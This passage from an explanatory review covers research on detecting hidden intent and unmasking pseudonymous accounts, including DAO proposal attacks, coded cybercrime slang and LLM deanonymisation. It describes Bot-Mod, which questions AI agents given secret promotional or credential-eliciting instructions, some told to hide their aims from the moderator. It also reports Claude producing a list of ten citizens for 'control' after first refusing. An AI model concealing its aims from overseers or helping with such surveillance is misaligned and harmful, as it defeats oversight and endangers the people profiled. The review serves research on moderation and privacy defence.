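Cai and colleagues did not test whether a model could infer a proposer's aims from forum discussions, where Compound's members argued about the Golden Boys. Other work uses models for different tasks. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) describes systems that sort and summarise proposals and recommend how to vote. *AgentDAO* (Ao, Liu and Zhang, 2025) uses language models to turn a plain-language request into a proposal's code. This could help honest members who can't program, but a reviewer built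 on the same model might overlook the model's own coding mistakes.

### Many wallets and one owner

Finding that one person controls many wallets helps establish identity but doesn't show intent. A person may use several wallets for security or privacy, and a hostile person may need only one. In most DAOs, splitting tokens between wallets doesn't create extra votes, because each token counts once. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* accordingly lists the detection of such wallets separately from the comparison of proposals' descriptions with their code.

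Splitting tokens across addresses can still hide how much voting power someone has. After the first goldCOMP proposal, a security researcher found 325,000 COMP that had followed the same route, leaving the exchange Bybit and having its votes delegated to new addresses. The researcher's warning was useful but incomplete, since the group eventually had about twice as many votes. With a complete count, opponents would have known how many votes they needed to win, but not what Humpy wanted the money for.

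Multiple wallets matter more where the rules give each person one vote, as in one of the two voting chambers that Feichtinger and colleagues describe at Optimism. Someone who votes there through two identities breaks the rule whatever their motive, so the organisers only need to establish that both identities belong to the same person.

### Delays, vetoes and spending limits

At Compound, better profiling of Humpy would probably have changed little. Humpy's conduct at Balancer was public, and critics had voiced their suspicions in May, but they had no way to act on them. Safeguards that apply to every proposal can provide one without anyone having to prove hostile intent first.

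| Safeguard | Tornado Cash | Compound | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing text with code | Useful if it also covers later changes | No help, because they matched | Checking false alarms |
| Extending a vote after a late surge | Little help, because voters were deceived | Time for opponents to respond | Slower decisions |
| Veto | Useful if somebody noticed the self-destruct function | Could have stopped the transfer | A few people can overrule the majority |
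| Spending limit | Little help, because the code created votes | A smaller loss at each vote | Large honest payments become harder |
| Profiling the proposer | Easy to mislead with a copied description | Suspicion was already public | Innocent proposers come under suspicion |

Delaying an approved proposal helps only if somebody can act during the delay. Compound waited two days before carrying out an approved proposal, which left time to bargain, but only the proposer could cancel it directly. Pahari and colleagues think a rule against late surges in votes would probably have stopped Proposal 289. Three of the 48 DAOs they studied, Angle, Origin and Frax, extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late. A fourth, Lido, allows only votes against a proposal on the last day.

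Vetoes have a mixed record. Pahari and colleagues counted ten attacks in which somebody acquired enough tokens to attempt a takeover. Five failed, and in each one trusted people could cancel the proposal or refuse to carry it out. But Yuan Finance also had someone with a veto, who did not use it, and the attack succeeded. At Venus, the veto holder cancelled a proposal to take control of the treasury even though most votes supported it. This protected the money but overruled the voters, which is what critics of vetoes fear. A veto holder may still have to judge intent in a close case, but can often ask the simpler question of whether the DAO could get its money back if allowing the proposal proved to be a mistake.

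Spending limits require even less judgement. If Compound had limited each proposal to 100,000 COMP, the Golden Boys would have had to win five votes to get the full amount, and their late surge would have surprised opponents only once. The rule would also need to cover transfers of control, since an attacker who can create votes or replace the administrator may be able to remove the limit.

Profiling could still help reviewers decide which proposals to read first. About 0.7% of the 10,190 proposals that Cai and colleagues scanned were malicious, a much higher rate than the one account in 10,000 on the imaginary platform. A detector with the same 90% recall and 1% false-positive rate would flag about 62 malicious proposals and 101 innocent ones, so its precision would be 38%. That would be enough for choosing which code to inspect, but a DAO that rejected every flagged proposal would turn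 away more innocent proposals than malicious ones.

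## Two tests of reading hidden intent

A DAO proposal comes with code, so a reviewer can check what its author says against what the code will do, but a chat message comes with nothing similar to check it against. In 2026 two groups of researchers tested ways to find out what a message's author had left unsaid. One group gave readers more of the conversation and let them look things up, and the other asked the author questions.

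### Coded talk in cybercrime chats

Discord is a chat service whose communities are called servers. In *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication*, Okatsu, Takada and colleagues (2026) asked how well people and language models understand difficult messages from servers linked to cybercrime. Members of such communities use slang, abbreviations and code words, which hide their meaning from outsiders and show other members that they belong.

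The researchers began with 1,280,548 messages that an earlier project had collected in October 2023 from 55 servers found by searching for words such as "drug" and "scam". They dropped quiet channels and those that contained only advertising. One of them picked 100 messages that looked hard to understand. Wiktionary lacked the relevant meaning of at least one term in 73 of these messages.

Three graduate students trained in language processing wrote down what each message meant at three stages, with more context each time. At first they saw only the message. Next they saw the 20 messages before it and the 20 after it. Finally they could read the channel's whole history, search the web, consult online dictionaries and ask a language model running locally. They could not change earlier answers. Afterwards they agreed on one reading of each message, and an information security expert reviewed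 the results. The agreed readings became the ground truth.

Two OpenAI models that anyone can download, GPT-OSS-20B and the larger GPT-OSS-120B, interpreted the same messages, first seeing each message alone and then with its 40 neighbouring messages. They had no search tools and no access to the rest of the channel. Three other students then decided by majority vote whether each interpretation matched the agreed reading.

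| Reader | What the reader had | Match | Partial match | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (average) | Message only | 2.7 | 4.0 | 93.3 |
| Students (average) | 40 neighbouring messages | 5.3 | 13.3 | 81.3 |
| Students (average) | Whole history and outside sources | 62.7 | 24.7 | 12.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Message only | 33 | 37 | 30 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 40 neighbouring messages | 41 | 32 | 27 |
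| GPT-OSS-120B | Message only | 37 | 31 | 32 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40 neighbouring messages | 58 | 23 | 19 |

The neighbouring messages barely helped the students, who could sometimes tell that a conversation was about an illegal deal without knowing what a particular word meant. The larger model gained 21 matches from the same messages, perhaps because its training data included more of the slang and the context only had to show which meaning applied. The smaller model's gain of eight is less certain, because there were only 100 messages and a model's answers vary between runs.

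The models' lead over the students is probably smaller than it looks. The students could answer "unknown", while the models were told to give a one-sentence interpretation, with no mention of that option. An "unknown" and a wrong guess both count as a mismatch, but a moderator would much prefer an "unknown". The students also worked in Japanese, though the slang was mostly English. Okatsu and colleagues recommend that future work use native speakers and people who know the communities, and a regular member of these servers might well have beaten both models.

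The students' jump to 62.7 matches also needs some caution. The same three students wrote the agreed readings after finishing the third round, so the figure partly measures how far each student agreed with the group. The study also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from looking up words in a dictionary and how much from reading a channel's whole history. Only reading the history exposes everyone who has written in the channel. Even the 40 neighbouring messages are more than a moderator would have when a message first appears, since half of them were posted after it.

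### Mistakes that read well

The models did worst when a code phrase also had a plausible innocent meaning. In one case, a model misread a coded reference to child sexual abuse material as a remark about food. In another, it interpreted the abbreviated name of an Australian department store as related to discounts. Deliberate misspellings and added symbols caused less trouble when there was enough context.

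Such errors are dangerous because the wrong reading seems plausible. A moderator who can't make sense of a message will probably look something up, but one who reads it as an ordinary remark about food has no reason to. The students' confidence did little to signal their errors either. In the third round they rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the average was 78.5 for readings that matched and 75.8 for those that did not. Two of the three students were, on average, more confident when wrong than when right.

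Some of the ground truth is doubtful as well. In one message, somebody proposes to google a two-letter abbreviation, and the students never worked out what it stood for. The students who judged the interpretations all gave the same label in only 61.6% of cases. They had to decide, for example, whether a reading of a cheerful Friday-night message was close enough if it missed the invitation to smoke cannabis. (In the example given to the judges, it counted as a mismatch.)

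Okatsu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to unfamiliar or ambiguous words, odd spelling, mixed languages, and overlapping conversations. Several conversations often run in one channel at once, so consecutive messages may be unrelated. Giving a model more history may therefore not solve the problem, because the model still has to find the few lines that matter.

The study tested comprehension, which is only part of reading intent. One message said that a pump-and-dump scheme, in which a group drives up a price to sell to latecomers, needs more than 1,000 participants and several large investors. A reader can understand this and still not know whether the author was organising a scheme, showing off or explaining why one had failed. But a moderator can't judge the intent of a message without understanding it, and the better model misread about one difficult message in five even with context.

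The study also reports no false-positive rate, because it did not measure how often a reader saw a crime in innocent slang. Okatsu and colleagues avoided telling the models to act as security analysts, since this might have made them read malice into ambiguous messages. A platform building a detector would be tempted to give it that role.

### Questioning agents on Moltbook

When the text doesn't reveal the author's intent, a moderator can ask the author. Al-Lawati, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tried this on AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to act on their own. Their system, Bot-Mod, appeared in May 2026, and their paper, *Moderation by Interrogation*, describes a version revised that October.

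They based their test on Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents that launched in January 2026. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) analysed 2.19 million posts and 11.25 million comments by 175,036 agents over 61 days. In 62.8% of the posts, agents were following a fixed procedure to create digital tokens. Bot-Mod is meant for conversation, which makes up much of the rest.

A person sets up each agent and gives it instructions that other users can't see. An agent told to advertise a product can post something that looks like friendly advice. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that agents respond not only to their instructions but also to one another and to what the platform shows them, which can lead to results that no single person controls. Bot-Mod tries to recover the aim in the instructions, with five possible aims to consider.

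| Intent | What the agent is trying to do | How it tries to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle promotion | Steer people towards a product or service it benefits from | Neutral |
| Narrative pushing | Move people towards an ideological or political position | Even-handed |
| Spam | Post the same few, mostly irrelevant offers as often as possible | Helpful, not repetitive |
| Elicitation | Get people to reveal passwords, keys or technical settings | Routine |
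| Organic contribution | Take part in the discussion, with no outside aim | It has nothing to hide |

The first four count as malicious. Bot-Mod starts by estimating the probability of each intent, using only the post, the community's name and, for a comment, the title of the post above it. The moderator is itself a language model, and the main tests used a small one, Qwen3-8B. The researchers calibrated these first estimates on training examples to bring them closer to real frequencies.

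Bot-Mod then questions the agent in a separate session. The agent keeps its hidden instructions, sees its own post again and learns that a moderator is reviewing it. There are three questions, and they are the same for every agent. (An earlier version of the system made up its own follow-up questions.)

Bot-Mod interprets the answers in an unusual way, using the moderator model's word probabilities instead of asking it whether an answer sounds honest. A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability, so it can also calculate the probability of text that somebody else wrote. Bot-Mod gives the moderator a description of one intent, as if that were the moderator's own aim, and measures how probable the agent's answer would then be. It repeats this for all five intents. An answer counts as evidence of promotion if a promoter would be more likely to give it than an honest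 participant would.

Raw probabilities can mislead. Almost any agent might reply that it just wanted to share something useful, and one description may make every kind of answer look more probable than another does. Bot-Mod therefore corrects for how probable typical answers are and measures how this answer differs from them. It also weights the result, which limits how far one answer can move the estimate.

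Let *P*₀(*t*) be the starting probability of intent *t*, and let *s*₁(*t*), *s*₂(*t*) and *s*₃(*t*) be the corrected and weighted log-likelihoods of the three answers under that intent. The updated probability is then:

*P*(*t*) = *P*₀(*t*) × exp(*s*₁(*t*) + *s*₂(*t*) + *s*₃(*t*)) / *Z*

Here *Z* is the sum of the same expression over all five intents, which makes the probabilities add up to 100%. Bot-Mod updates the estimate after each answer and stops asking questions once the estimate meets a set criterion or the questions run out.

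### An illustration with two intents

Suppose there are only two possible intents, organic contribution and promotion, with probabilities of 80% and 20% based on the post alone. The odds of promotion are then 20 to 80, or 0.25. With two intents, only the difference between their scores matters, and this difference is the weighted log-likelihood ratio. Suppose it favours promotion by 0.7 for the first answer and 1.2 for the second. The first answer then multiplies the odds by *e*^0.7, or about 2.0, and the second by *e*^1.2, or about 3.3.

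| Stage | Odds of promotion | Probability of promotion |
|---|---|---|
| After reading the post | 0.25 | 20% |
| After the first answer | 0.50 | 33% |
| After the second answer | 1.67 | 63% |

If the stopping rule required 90%, Bot-Mod would ask the third question. It would reach 90% only if, after correction and weighting, the third answer were more than five times as probable from a promoter as from an honest participant.

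If the starting estimate had been 1% instead of 20%, the same two answers would have raised the probability of promotion to only 6%. A starting estimate calibrated on a test set full of malicious agents would therefore make Bot-Mod too suspicious on a forum where few agents are malicious, even if Bot-Mod scored every answer perfectly.

Adding the scores also treats the answers as independent evidence. They may not be, because the agent can see its earlier answers. The moderator scores each answer without seeing the earlier ones, so an excuse given twice could be counted twice. The weighting may reduce this problem, but it can't distinguish a repeated excuse from a second, independent clue.

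### How well Bot-Mod did

Al-Lawati and colleagues assigned the agents their intentions so that they would know the right answers. Their dataset, Molt-Intent, combines invented agents with real Moltbook communities. According to an earlier version of the paper, GPT-5 wrote the hidden instructions, and GPT-5.1 checked that each set matched the chosen intent and community. The researchers discarded any set that GPT-5.1 could not confirm, which probably removed some of the more ambiguous cases. Three small models, Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, then played the agents, writing their posts and comments and answering the moderator.

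The main measure, a composite F1, combines a score for telling malicious agents from harmless ones with a score for naming the right intent, and gives more weight to the first. Bot-Mod scored 0.736 on familiar data and 0.684 on unfamiliar data. The unfamiliar data came from different Moltbook communities but used the same five intents, so it didn't test Bot-Mod on new ones. Bot-Mod also beat its competitors on an outside dataset about social engineering, which means tricking people into giving something away.

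On familiar data, Bot-Mod caught 67% of the malicious agents and wrongly flagged 9.1% of the harmless ones. On unfamiliar data, it caught 58% and wrongly flagged 7.0%. Its precision, the share of flagged agents that were malicious, was 85% on familiar data and 87% on unfamiliar data. Together, these figures imply that over 40% of the agents in the tests were malicious. If one agent in 100 were malicious and Bot-Mod caught and wrongly flagged agents at the same rates, its precision would be only 7% or 8%.

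Before any questioning, Bot-Mod's starting estimate scored 0.610 on familiar data and 0.604 on unfamiliar data. Questioning raised these scores by 0.126 and 0.080, respectively. In the earlier version, questioning helped more with comments than with posts, which makes sense because comments are shorter and contain less information about intent.

Al-Lawati and colleagues report that Bot-Mod scored 22% above the best competing method on familiar data and 14% above it on unfamiliar data. That comparison favors Bot-Mod a little, because the competitor read only the post. When they let other methods read the same questions and answers, the best of them scored 0.666 on familiar data and 0.661 on unfamiliar data, and Bot-Mod's lead shrank to about 11% and 3%. Most of its advantage on unfamiliar data therefore seems to come from having the answers rather than from how it scores them.

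Bot-Mod's scoring matters much more for innocent agents. The next table shows how ordinary methods using the same moderator model performed on familiar data when they received the answers as well as the post.

| Method | F1, post only | F1, with answers | Harmless agents flagged, post only | Harmless agents flagged, with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the most likely intent | 0.601 | 0.665 | 5.5% | 15.8% |
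| Reason step by step first | 0.508 | 0.599 | 6.1% | 23.9% |
| Criticise and revise a first guess | 0.426 | 0.386 | 18.5% | 69.1% |
| Bot-Mod | 0.610 | 0.736 | not reported | 9.1% |

Every ordinary method flagged many more harmless agents as malicious after reading their answers. The method that criticised and revised its first guess flagged more than two-thirds of them. The study doesn't establish why, but perhaps a transcript of a moderator questioning someone looks incriminating whatever the answers are. Bot-Mod may avoid some of this because it has to consider how an innocent agent would answer the same question. On familiar data, it still flagged more harmless agents than the simplest method did from the post alone. When Al-Lawati and colleagues adjusted Bot-Mod's threshold so that both methods flagged 5.5% of harmless agents, Bot-Mod caught 60% of malicious agents and the simplest method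 caught 50%.

Choosing a moderator model by F1 alone can lead to many false accusations. When Mistral-7B replaced Qwen3-8B as the moderator, Bot-Mod's F1 rose slightly, to 0.738 on familiar data and 0.712 on unfamiliar data. But Bot-Mod then flagged 35% of harmless agents on familiar data and 40% on unfamiliar data.

One competitor, AgentXposed, adapted methods used on people. It scored each agent on six personality traits, asked questions based on the Reid technique, a police interrogation method, and flagged agents whose trait scores shifted by more than a set amount. It caught 47% of malicious agents on familiar data and wrongly flagged 24% of harmless ones, which was worse on both counts than simply asking a model about the post. Agents may not have stable personalities, so this result is little evidence of whether trait scores would work on humans, but it does show that a system can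 measure traits in some detail and still learn little about intent.

Bot-Mod correctly labelled only 30% and 21% of spam agents as spam in the two tests, though some of those it mislabelled would still have counted as malicious under another label. It probably did poorly because spam is largely defined by repetition, which one post and three answers can't show. Al-Lawati and colleagues argued in the earlier version that conventional filters usually handle spam. A simple count of near-identical posts would probably detect it better than any interview.

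Bot-Mod's overall results held up fairly well against agents instructed to hide their aims from a moderator. But the agents and the moderator were all small models, far weaker than the best available by late 2026. Agents running on Qwen3-8B were already harder to read than the others, which the earlier version of the paper attributes to better concealment. Stronger models might be better at both hiding intent and detecting it, so it is hard to predict whether agents or moderators would gain more.

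### What carries over to people

Assigning intentions gives researchers a ground truth for agents that it can't give them for people. An agent's assigned aim is written in its instructions, which the researchers can read. A person may recommend a product because they like it, because a friend sells it, and because they enjoy having the answer. They may not know which reason mattered most, and their reasons may have changed by the time a moderator asks.

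The scoring method also suits agents better than people. Bot-Mod uses one language model to predict how another would answer if it had been given a particular instruction. The two models are built in similar ways and trained on similar text, so the predictions could be fairly good. There is much less reason to think that a model can predict how a frightened teenager or a bored fraudster would answer the same three questions.

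Experiments on stated intentions give some idea of how hard it is to infer intent from text. In *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions*, Kleinberg, van der Toolen and colleagues (2018) asked some people to describe a real plan for the coming weekend and others to invent an account of an activity they had said they were not planning. Software that counted types of words and details correctly classified more than 80% of participants in the first experiment, which also included people writing about the previous weekend. In a second experiment with new participants, accuracy fell to 63%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

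The researchers expected honest statements to contain more specific details, but the liars mentioned more people and places, perhaps because they had prepared too carefully. A moderator who treats vague answers as suspicious could therefore misjudge both liars and honest people. Kleinberg and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment at international airports, in which passengers told to lie about their trip gave accounts that were less plausible and more contradictory, but no less detailed.

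Kleinberg and colleagues review mixed evidence on whether unexpected questions help catch people who have rehearsed. Honest people and liars differed in how much detail they gave when answering such questions in some studies but not in others. Bot-Mod's fixed questions would have an extra weakness with people, who could tell one another what the moderators ask.

Later programs did somewhat better, within limits. In *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023) used a collection of 1,640 true and false statements about future plans, on which earlier programs had reached about 64% to 71% accuracy. They trained a small language model that improved on earlier results when its training included the kind of statement it would later judge. They do not list its test on an unfamiliar kind of statement among those successes, and a forum facing a new kind of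 deception would need the model to judge unfamiliar statements. They also cite research in which adding human judgement to a program made it less accurate.

These models were fairly small, and a current one might do better. But the lies in the weekend experiments were assigned, so the people telling them had far less at stake than someone trying to avoid a ban. An honest person facing a ban may also write stiffly, leave out embarrassing facts or ask a chatbot to draft a reply, any of which could make the answer look less sincere.

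Bot-Mod's closed list of intents would be a serious problem if it were used on people. The five probabilities must add up to 100%, so an author with a sixth aim is still placed under one of the five. The only harmless option describes a participant with nothing to conceal, but many harmless people conceal something. For example, a woman might ask a technical forum how other members have set up their home routers because she fears that a former partner can still get into hers. She doesn't want to explain this to strangers, so she answers a moderator's questions evasively. On Bot-Mod's list, she would look most like somebody trying to collect technical settings.

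Adding an "other" category would help only partly. The moderator model scores an answer by how likely somebody with a given intent would be to say it, and "other" gives no basis for estimating that. A simpler remedy is to let the system return no verdict when none of the listed intents explains the answers well. The students in the Discord study could answer "unknown", and a moderation tool should have the same option.

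Questioning a software agent also causes little disruption. It can reply at once in a separate session without interrupting its other work, and an innocent agent won't leave the forum because it feels insulted. A person has to stop and write a defence, perhaps in a second language, and may have to reveal a job, an illness or a family problem to make an innocent explanation believable. Some people will refuse, and refusal is hard to score because a spammer and someone who values privacy might both do it. A system that counts refusal as evidence of guilt makes answering compulsory in practice.

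These drawbacks are worse when hostile accounts are rare, as on the imaginary platform, because nearly everyone the moderators questioned would be innocent. The moderators would then be storing sensitive information about people who had done nothing wrong. Questioning is easier to justify when a moderator already has specific evidence and would otherwise ban the account, because it gives the person a chance to correct a mistake.

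Moderators can use some of Bot-Mod's methods without the software. Before questioning an account, a moderator can write down an estimate of its intent, to see later how much the answers changed it. The moderator can then consider how likely an innocent person would be to give the same answers. Asking everyone the same questions, for example when they sign up, shows what ordinary answers look like and singles nobody out. Asking what someone plans to do is more useful than asking whether they mean well, because a moderator can later compare the plan with what the account did.

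## Linking a pseudonymous account to a person

The woman who asked a technical forum about home routers had an important protection in that her former partner didn't know the account was hers. If a moderator wrongly decides that she is collecting technical settings, she loses the account but can open another. If the moderator also knows her name and gives it to the police or her employer, the mistake affects her offline too. A correct guess could hurt her even more, because anyone who linked the account to her and worked out why she was asking would learn that she was frightened and that her router might not be secure.

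Linking an account to a person can also harm people who never used the account. Researchers at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies digital threats to human rights, advised Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board on how China monitors its citizens and diaspora in Canada. Their *Response to request for information from the Research Directorate* (Dirks, Aljizawi and colleagues, 2026) describes threats against relatives in China as a specific feature of this monitoring. Officials can't tell from a username alone who a user's relatives are, but a real name can lead them to the user's parents. If the match is wrong, suspicion falls on a stranger who resembles the account's owner.

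### From tables of data to ordinary posts

Researchers could identify people from very little information long before language models. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) traces the history back to Latanya Sweeney, who showed that zip code, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87% of the US population. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film website IMDb, using only a few of each person's film preferences. A year later they matched people across social networks by their patterns of connections. Others showed that four points in a phone's location record could pick out 95% of people.

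These methods needed either data already in tables or many hours of a skilled investigator's time. Studies of writing style used ordinary text, but a well-known series of tests in that field included only around 100 authors at a time.

In 2024 Robin Staab and colleagues found that language models could infer an author's location, occupation and income from text with high accuracy. A skilled investigator would have noticed the same clues, so the models mainly lowered the cost of finding them. In 2025 Yuntao Du and colleagues built AutoProfiler, a system of four AI agents that extracted sensitive attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85–92% accuracy. Such a profile can do harm even without a name, and European data law gives political opinions special protection. AutoProfiler only inferred attributes, so its developers had to search LinkedIn by hand to see whether those attributes led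 to a person.

Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists. Early in 2026, Tianshi Li used AI agents that could search the web to try to identify the scientists in 24 of the transcripts, and succeeded with six.

### How the 2026 study matched accounts

Lermen and colleagues then tested the whole process on thousands of accounts. A language model reads an account's posts and extracts clues to identity, and software finds the most similar profiles in a pool of candidates. A model then compares the best matches and either chooses one or gives no answer. It also gives a confidence score, so the researchers can make fewer mistakes by accepting fewer matches. The researchers withheld their matching code and their processed datasets to make misuse harder.

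The next table shows the system's recall when the researchers set it so that 99% of the matches it proposed were correct. Recall here is the share of people with a true match whom the system correctly found.

| Test | How the researchers knew the true match | Candidates | Older method | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | Users had put a link to their LinkedIn profile in their public biography | About 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
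| Reddit film forums | The researchers split each user's posts between the main film forum and five smaller ones | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| Reddit over time | The researchers split each user's comments into an earlier and a later set, a year apart | 10,000 | Close to 0% | About a third |

In their first test, Lermen and colleagues removed names, links and other direct identifiers from accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They then took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people's Hacker News accounts. They report two different recall figures for the full pool of 89,000 candidates, 45.1% and 33.0%, so the exact figure is uncertain.

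The older method adapts the one Narayanan and Shmatikov used on Netflix ratings. It counts what two profiles have in common and gives more weight to rare items. It was bound to do poorly on careers, which don't fit neatly into a table. The film test was fairer because both methods used the same model-extracted list of films, ratings and dates. At 99% precision, the older method still found nobody, and the newer one found very few people. For the LinkedIn test, a more useful comparison is with the similarity search alone, which found 4.4% of people. Most of the improvement therefore came from having a model compare the candidates.

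The study's best-known result is a recall of up to 68% at 90% precision, which the LinkedIn test reached with 1,000 candidates. Recall was about 55% with all 89,000 candidates, and 8.5% in the film test.

Lermen and colleagues also gave AI agents access to the open web and asked them to identify 338 Hacker News users from edited profiles. The agents named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, a recall of 67% and a precision of 90%. Each profile cost $1 to $4. On Reddit, the agents identified 13 of 25 academics, with five wrong answers, and nine of 36 people who had asked for career advice, with one wrong answer. The researchers think the career posts were harder because many discussed software work in general terms, without naming an employer or project.

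All these people had made their own identities public, except in a test on 33 of the scientists Anthropic had interviewed. The agents proposed names for 11 of the 33, and the researchers judged nine correct. The researchers had to check the names by hand and acknowledge that they can't be sure of the true rate.

### More candidates, more text or no match at all

A larger pool of candidates contains more people who resemble the right person. Lermen and colleagues measured the effect of pool size in the LinkedIn test at 90% precision.

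| Candidates | Recall, similarity search alone | Recall, with a model comparing matches |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74.0% | 82.0% |
| 1,000 | 47.6% | 68.3% |
| 10,000 | 40.3% | 63.2% |
| 89,000 | 26.6% | 55.2% |
| 1 million (projected) | 12.1% | 45.1% |

The full method's recall falls by about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase in the candidate pool. If the trend continued, recall would still be 27% with 100 million candidates, but that pool would be over 1,000 times larger than any the researchers tested. For the Reddit test that split comments over time, they project a recall of about 35% with a million candidates and warn that the margin of error is large.

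The amount of text matters at least as much. In the film test, the system found 3.1% of people whose two sets of posts had only one film in common, 23.2% of those with five to nine, and 48.1% of those with ten or more. Nearly half the users were in the first group. A forum's most active members are therefore the easiest to name, and a detector that reads every post is also most likely to flag them by mistake.

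In most of these tests, every person had a true match among the candidates. Someone searching for the owner of a real account can't know whether the owner is among the candidates, and if the owner isn't, any match they name is wrong. The precision formula for rare intentions also applies here, with the chance of a match as the base rate. To test the effect of missing matches, Lermen and colleagues added 5,000 Reddit users who had no match. They report that recall stayed at 9% or more at 90% precision, even if only one person in 10,000 had a match.

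That last result is much less certain than it sounds. For 90% of the system's identifications to be correct when matches are so rare, it must wrongly name only about one in a million of the people without a match. A test on 5,000 such people can't measure so low a rate. The 90% figure must come from a setting at which the system named none of them, but the true error rate could still be as high as 0.06%, in which case only about 1.5% of its identifications would be correct. The researchers note that their estimates vary a lot when matches are rare.

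Linking also compounds an intent detector's mistakes. If the imaginary platform with 100 hostile accounts tried to name the owners of all 10,089 accounts on its list, with 68% recall, 90% precision and every owner in the pool, it would get about 7,620 names. About 61 would be hostile users, 6,800 would be innocent users, and 760 would be people who had nothing to do with the accounts.

### Were the test accounts too easy?

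Lermen and colleagues themselves raise the most serious criticism of these datasets. People who link to their LinkedIn profile aren't trying to hide, so even after the link is removed, their posts probably contain more clues than those of someone who fears exposure, such as a whistleblower. Splitting one account in two avoids this problem, but the two halves are likely to be more alike than a person's public and secret accounts.

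They reply that nobody can check a match for a user who has never revealed their identity, and that the method worked in several quite different tests. They also argue that recall may be lower for ordinary accounts but wrong guesses should be no more common, so an answer would still probably be right. This doesn't quite follow, because precision also depends on the number of correct answers. The web agents made 226 correct identifications and 25 wrong ones. If the agents correctly identified only a third as many people in a more careful group and made the same number of mistakes, their precision would fall from 90% to 75%.

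The models may also have seen Reddit and Hacker News posts in training and memorized who wrote them. Lermen and colleagues argue that memorization alone wouldn't explain why results improved when the models reasoned more. In the film test, for example, recall at 90% precision rose from 5.2% to 8.5%. Lermen and colleagues add that memorization would be just as bad for a user's privacy.

They conclude that pseudonymity "does not provide meaningful protection online". That is a reasonable warning for someone with years of detailed posts about their work and home town, but it seems too strong for someone who posts occasionally about films, whom the system nearly always failed to find. The models in these tests date from late 2025, so current ones would probably find more people in both groups.

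### Rewriting posts to hide their author

A model that can spot revealing details can also help to remove them. *Large language models are advanced anonymizers* (Staab et al., ICLR 2025) describes a system in which one model tries to infer a writer's attributes from a text, another rewrites the wording that revealed them, and the process repeats. Staab and colleagues found that this protected privacy better than commercial anonymisation tools and left the text more useful.

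Removing identifying details inevitably makes some posts less useful, because those details are often the reason for posting. Suppose a nurse asks how other small hospitals in her valley manage night shifts with two staff. Rewriting her question to ask about "staffing at work" would protect her but make it too vague to answer. Staab's method can make the location less specific and keep the detail about night shifts, but she would still have to decide whether the remaining details revealed too much.

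Other researchers have found that such details often survive. According to Lermen and colleagues, Rui Xin and colleagues showed in 2025 that commercial tools for removing personal information from medical records and chatbot conversations left enough context to infer sensitive attributes. In 2026 Nataša Krčo and colleagues published RAT-Bench, a test for text anonymisers, and found that context still revealed who people were after explicit identifiers were removed. In contrast, Alex Nyffenegger and colleagues found in 2024 that models which could identify many people from Wikipedia text struggled with anonymised Swiss court decisions. However, courts redact carefully, and those models are now old.

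Rewriting also protects only future posts. Lermen and colleagues built their Reddit datasets from public archives of old comments, and editing or deleting a comment doesn't remove it from copies that others already hold. Platforms could make new copies harder to collect by limiting how fast outsiders can download user data, detecting automated collection and restricting bulk exports. These measures would also hinder honest researchers, but they wouldn't require anyone to judge a user's intent.

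AI companies could try to detect people who use their models for deanonymisation. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about this, because each step of the process looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. Older techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to answers drawn from a database, don't suit forums well, because forums publish whole sentences rather than statistics.

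### State-linked surveillance with Claude

People with links to governments are already using language models for similar work. Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes surveillance operations that the company found and disrupted between January and July 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they don't show how common such misuse is.

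One operator was building a commercial surveillance product for, or as part of, the company S2T Unlocking Cyberspace. The operator gave Claude social media posts in batches of about 25 and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leanings, with a confidence rating for each. The system also sorted members of the diaspora into supporters and opponents of the government. Anthropic banned the account in June, while the product was still at the pilot stage.

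Two Iranian units connected accounts to people. One used Claude to build tools that matched messaging accounts and phone numbers to identities. It also built a browser extension, disguised as a guide to prayer times, that collected the identities of social media users. The other unit analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Both units fed information into a case-management system called Arman. Each person's file in Arman contained their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, along with a tab for "action", so an official could read a guess about someone's beliefs and decide what to do to them from the same file.

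In China, operators linked to local police and state security tried to infer people's intent, including which citizens were likely to file official complaints, so that the authorities could intercept them first. Claude refused one request for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. When the user tried again, it produced guidance naming ten private citizens for "control", which could mean stopping their complaints, summoning them for coercive questioning or watching them closely. Intending to file a complaint is harmless, so a correct guess would have hurt the person as much as a wrong one.

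Another operation combined identity, attributes and intent. The operator collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, and used Claude to match identities across platforms and profile Uyghurs in Syria. It looked for people under financial stress or separated from their families, and noted who had relatives in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. It then tried to recruit informants with access to Uyghur units in the Syrian army. Anthropic believes, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

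Anthropic gives no figures for how often any of these profiles were right. Accuracy may not matter much to the users, because an official who doesn't mind harming innocent people can act on a very weak guess.

Claude's safeguards worked best when the request was explicit. In the Iranian case, Claude refused direct requests for profiling and propaganda but helped with many of the tools. Banning accounts also has limits. A consultant working for Mali's intelligence service used Claude to design a system that could monitor about 25 million SIM cards and identify speakers by voice when they changed cards. The finished system ran on the service's own computers with a local language model, so banning the consultant's account did not stop it.

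### What Citizen Lab's researchers want AI companies to do

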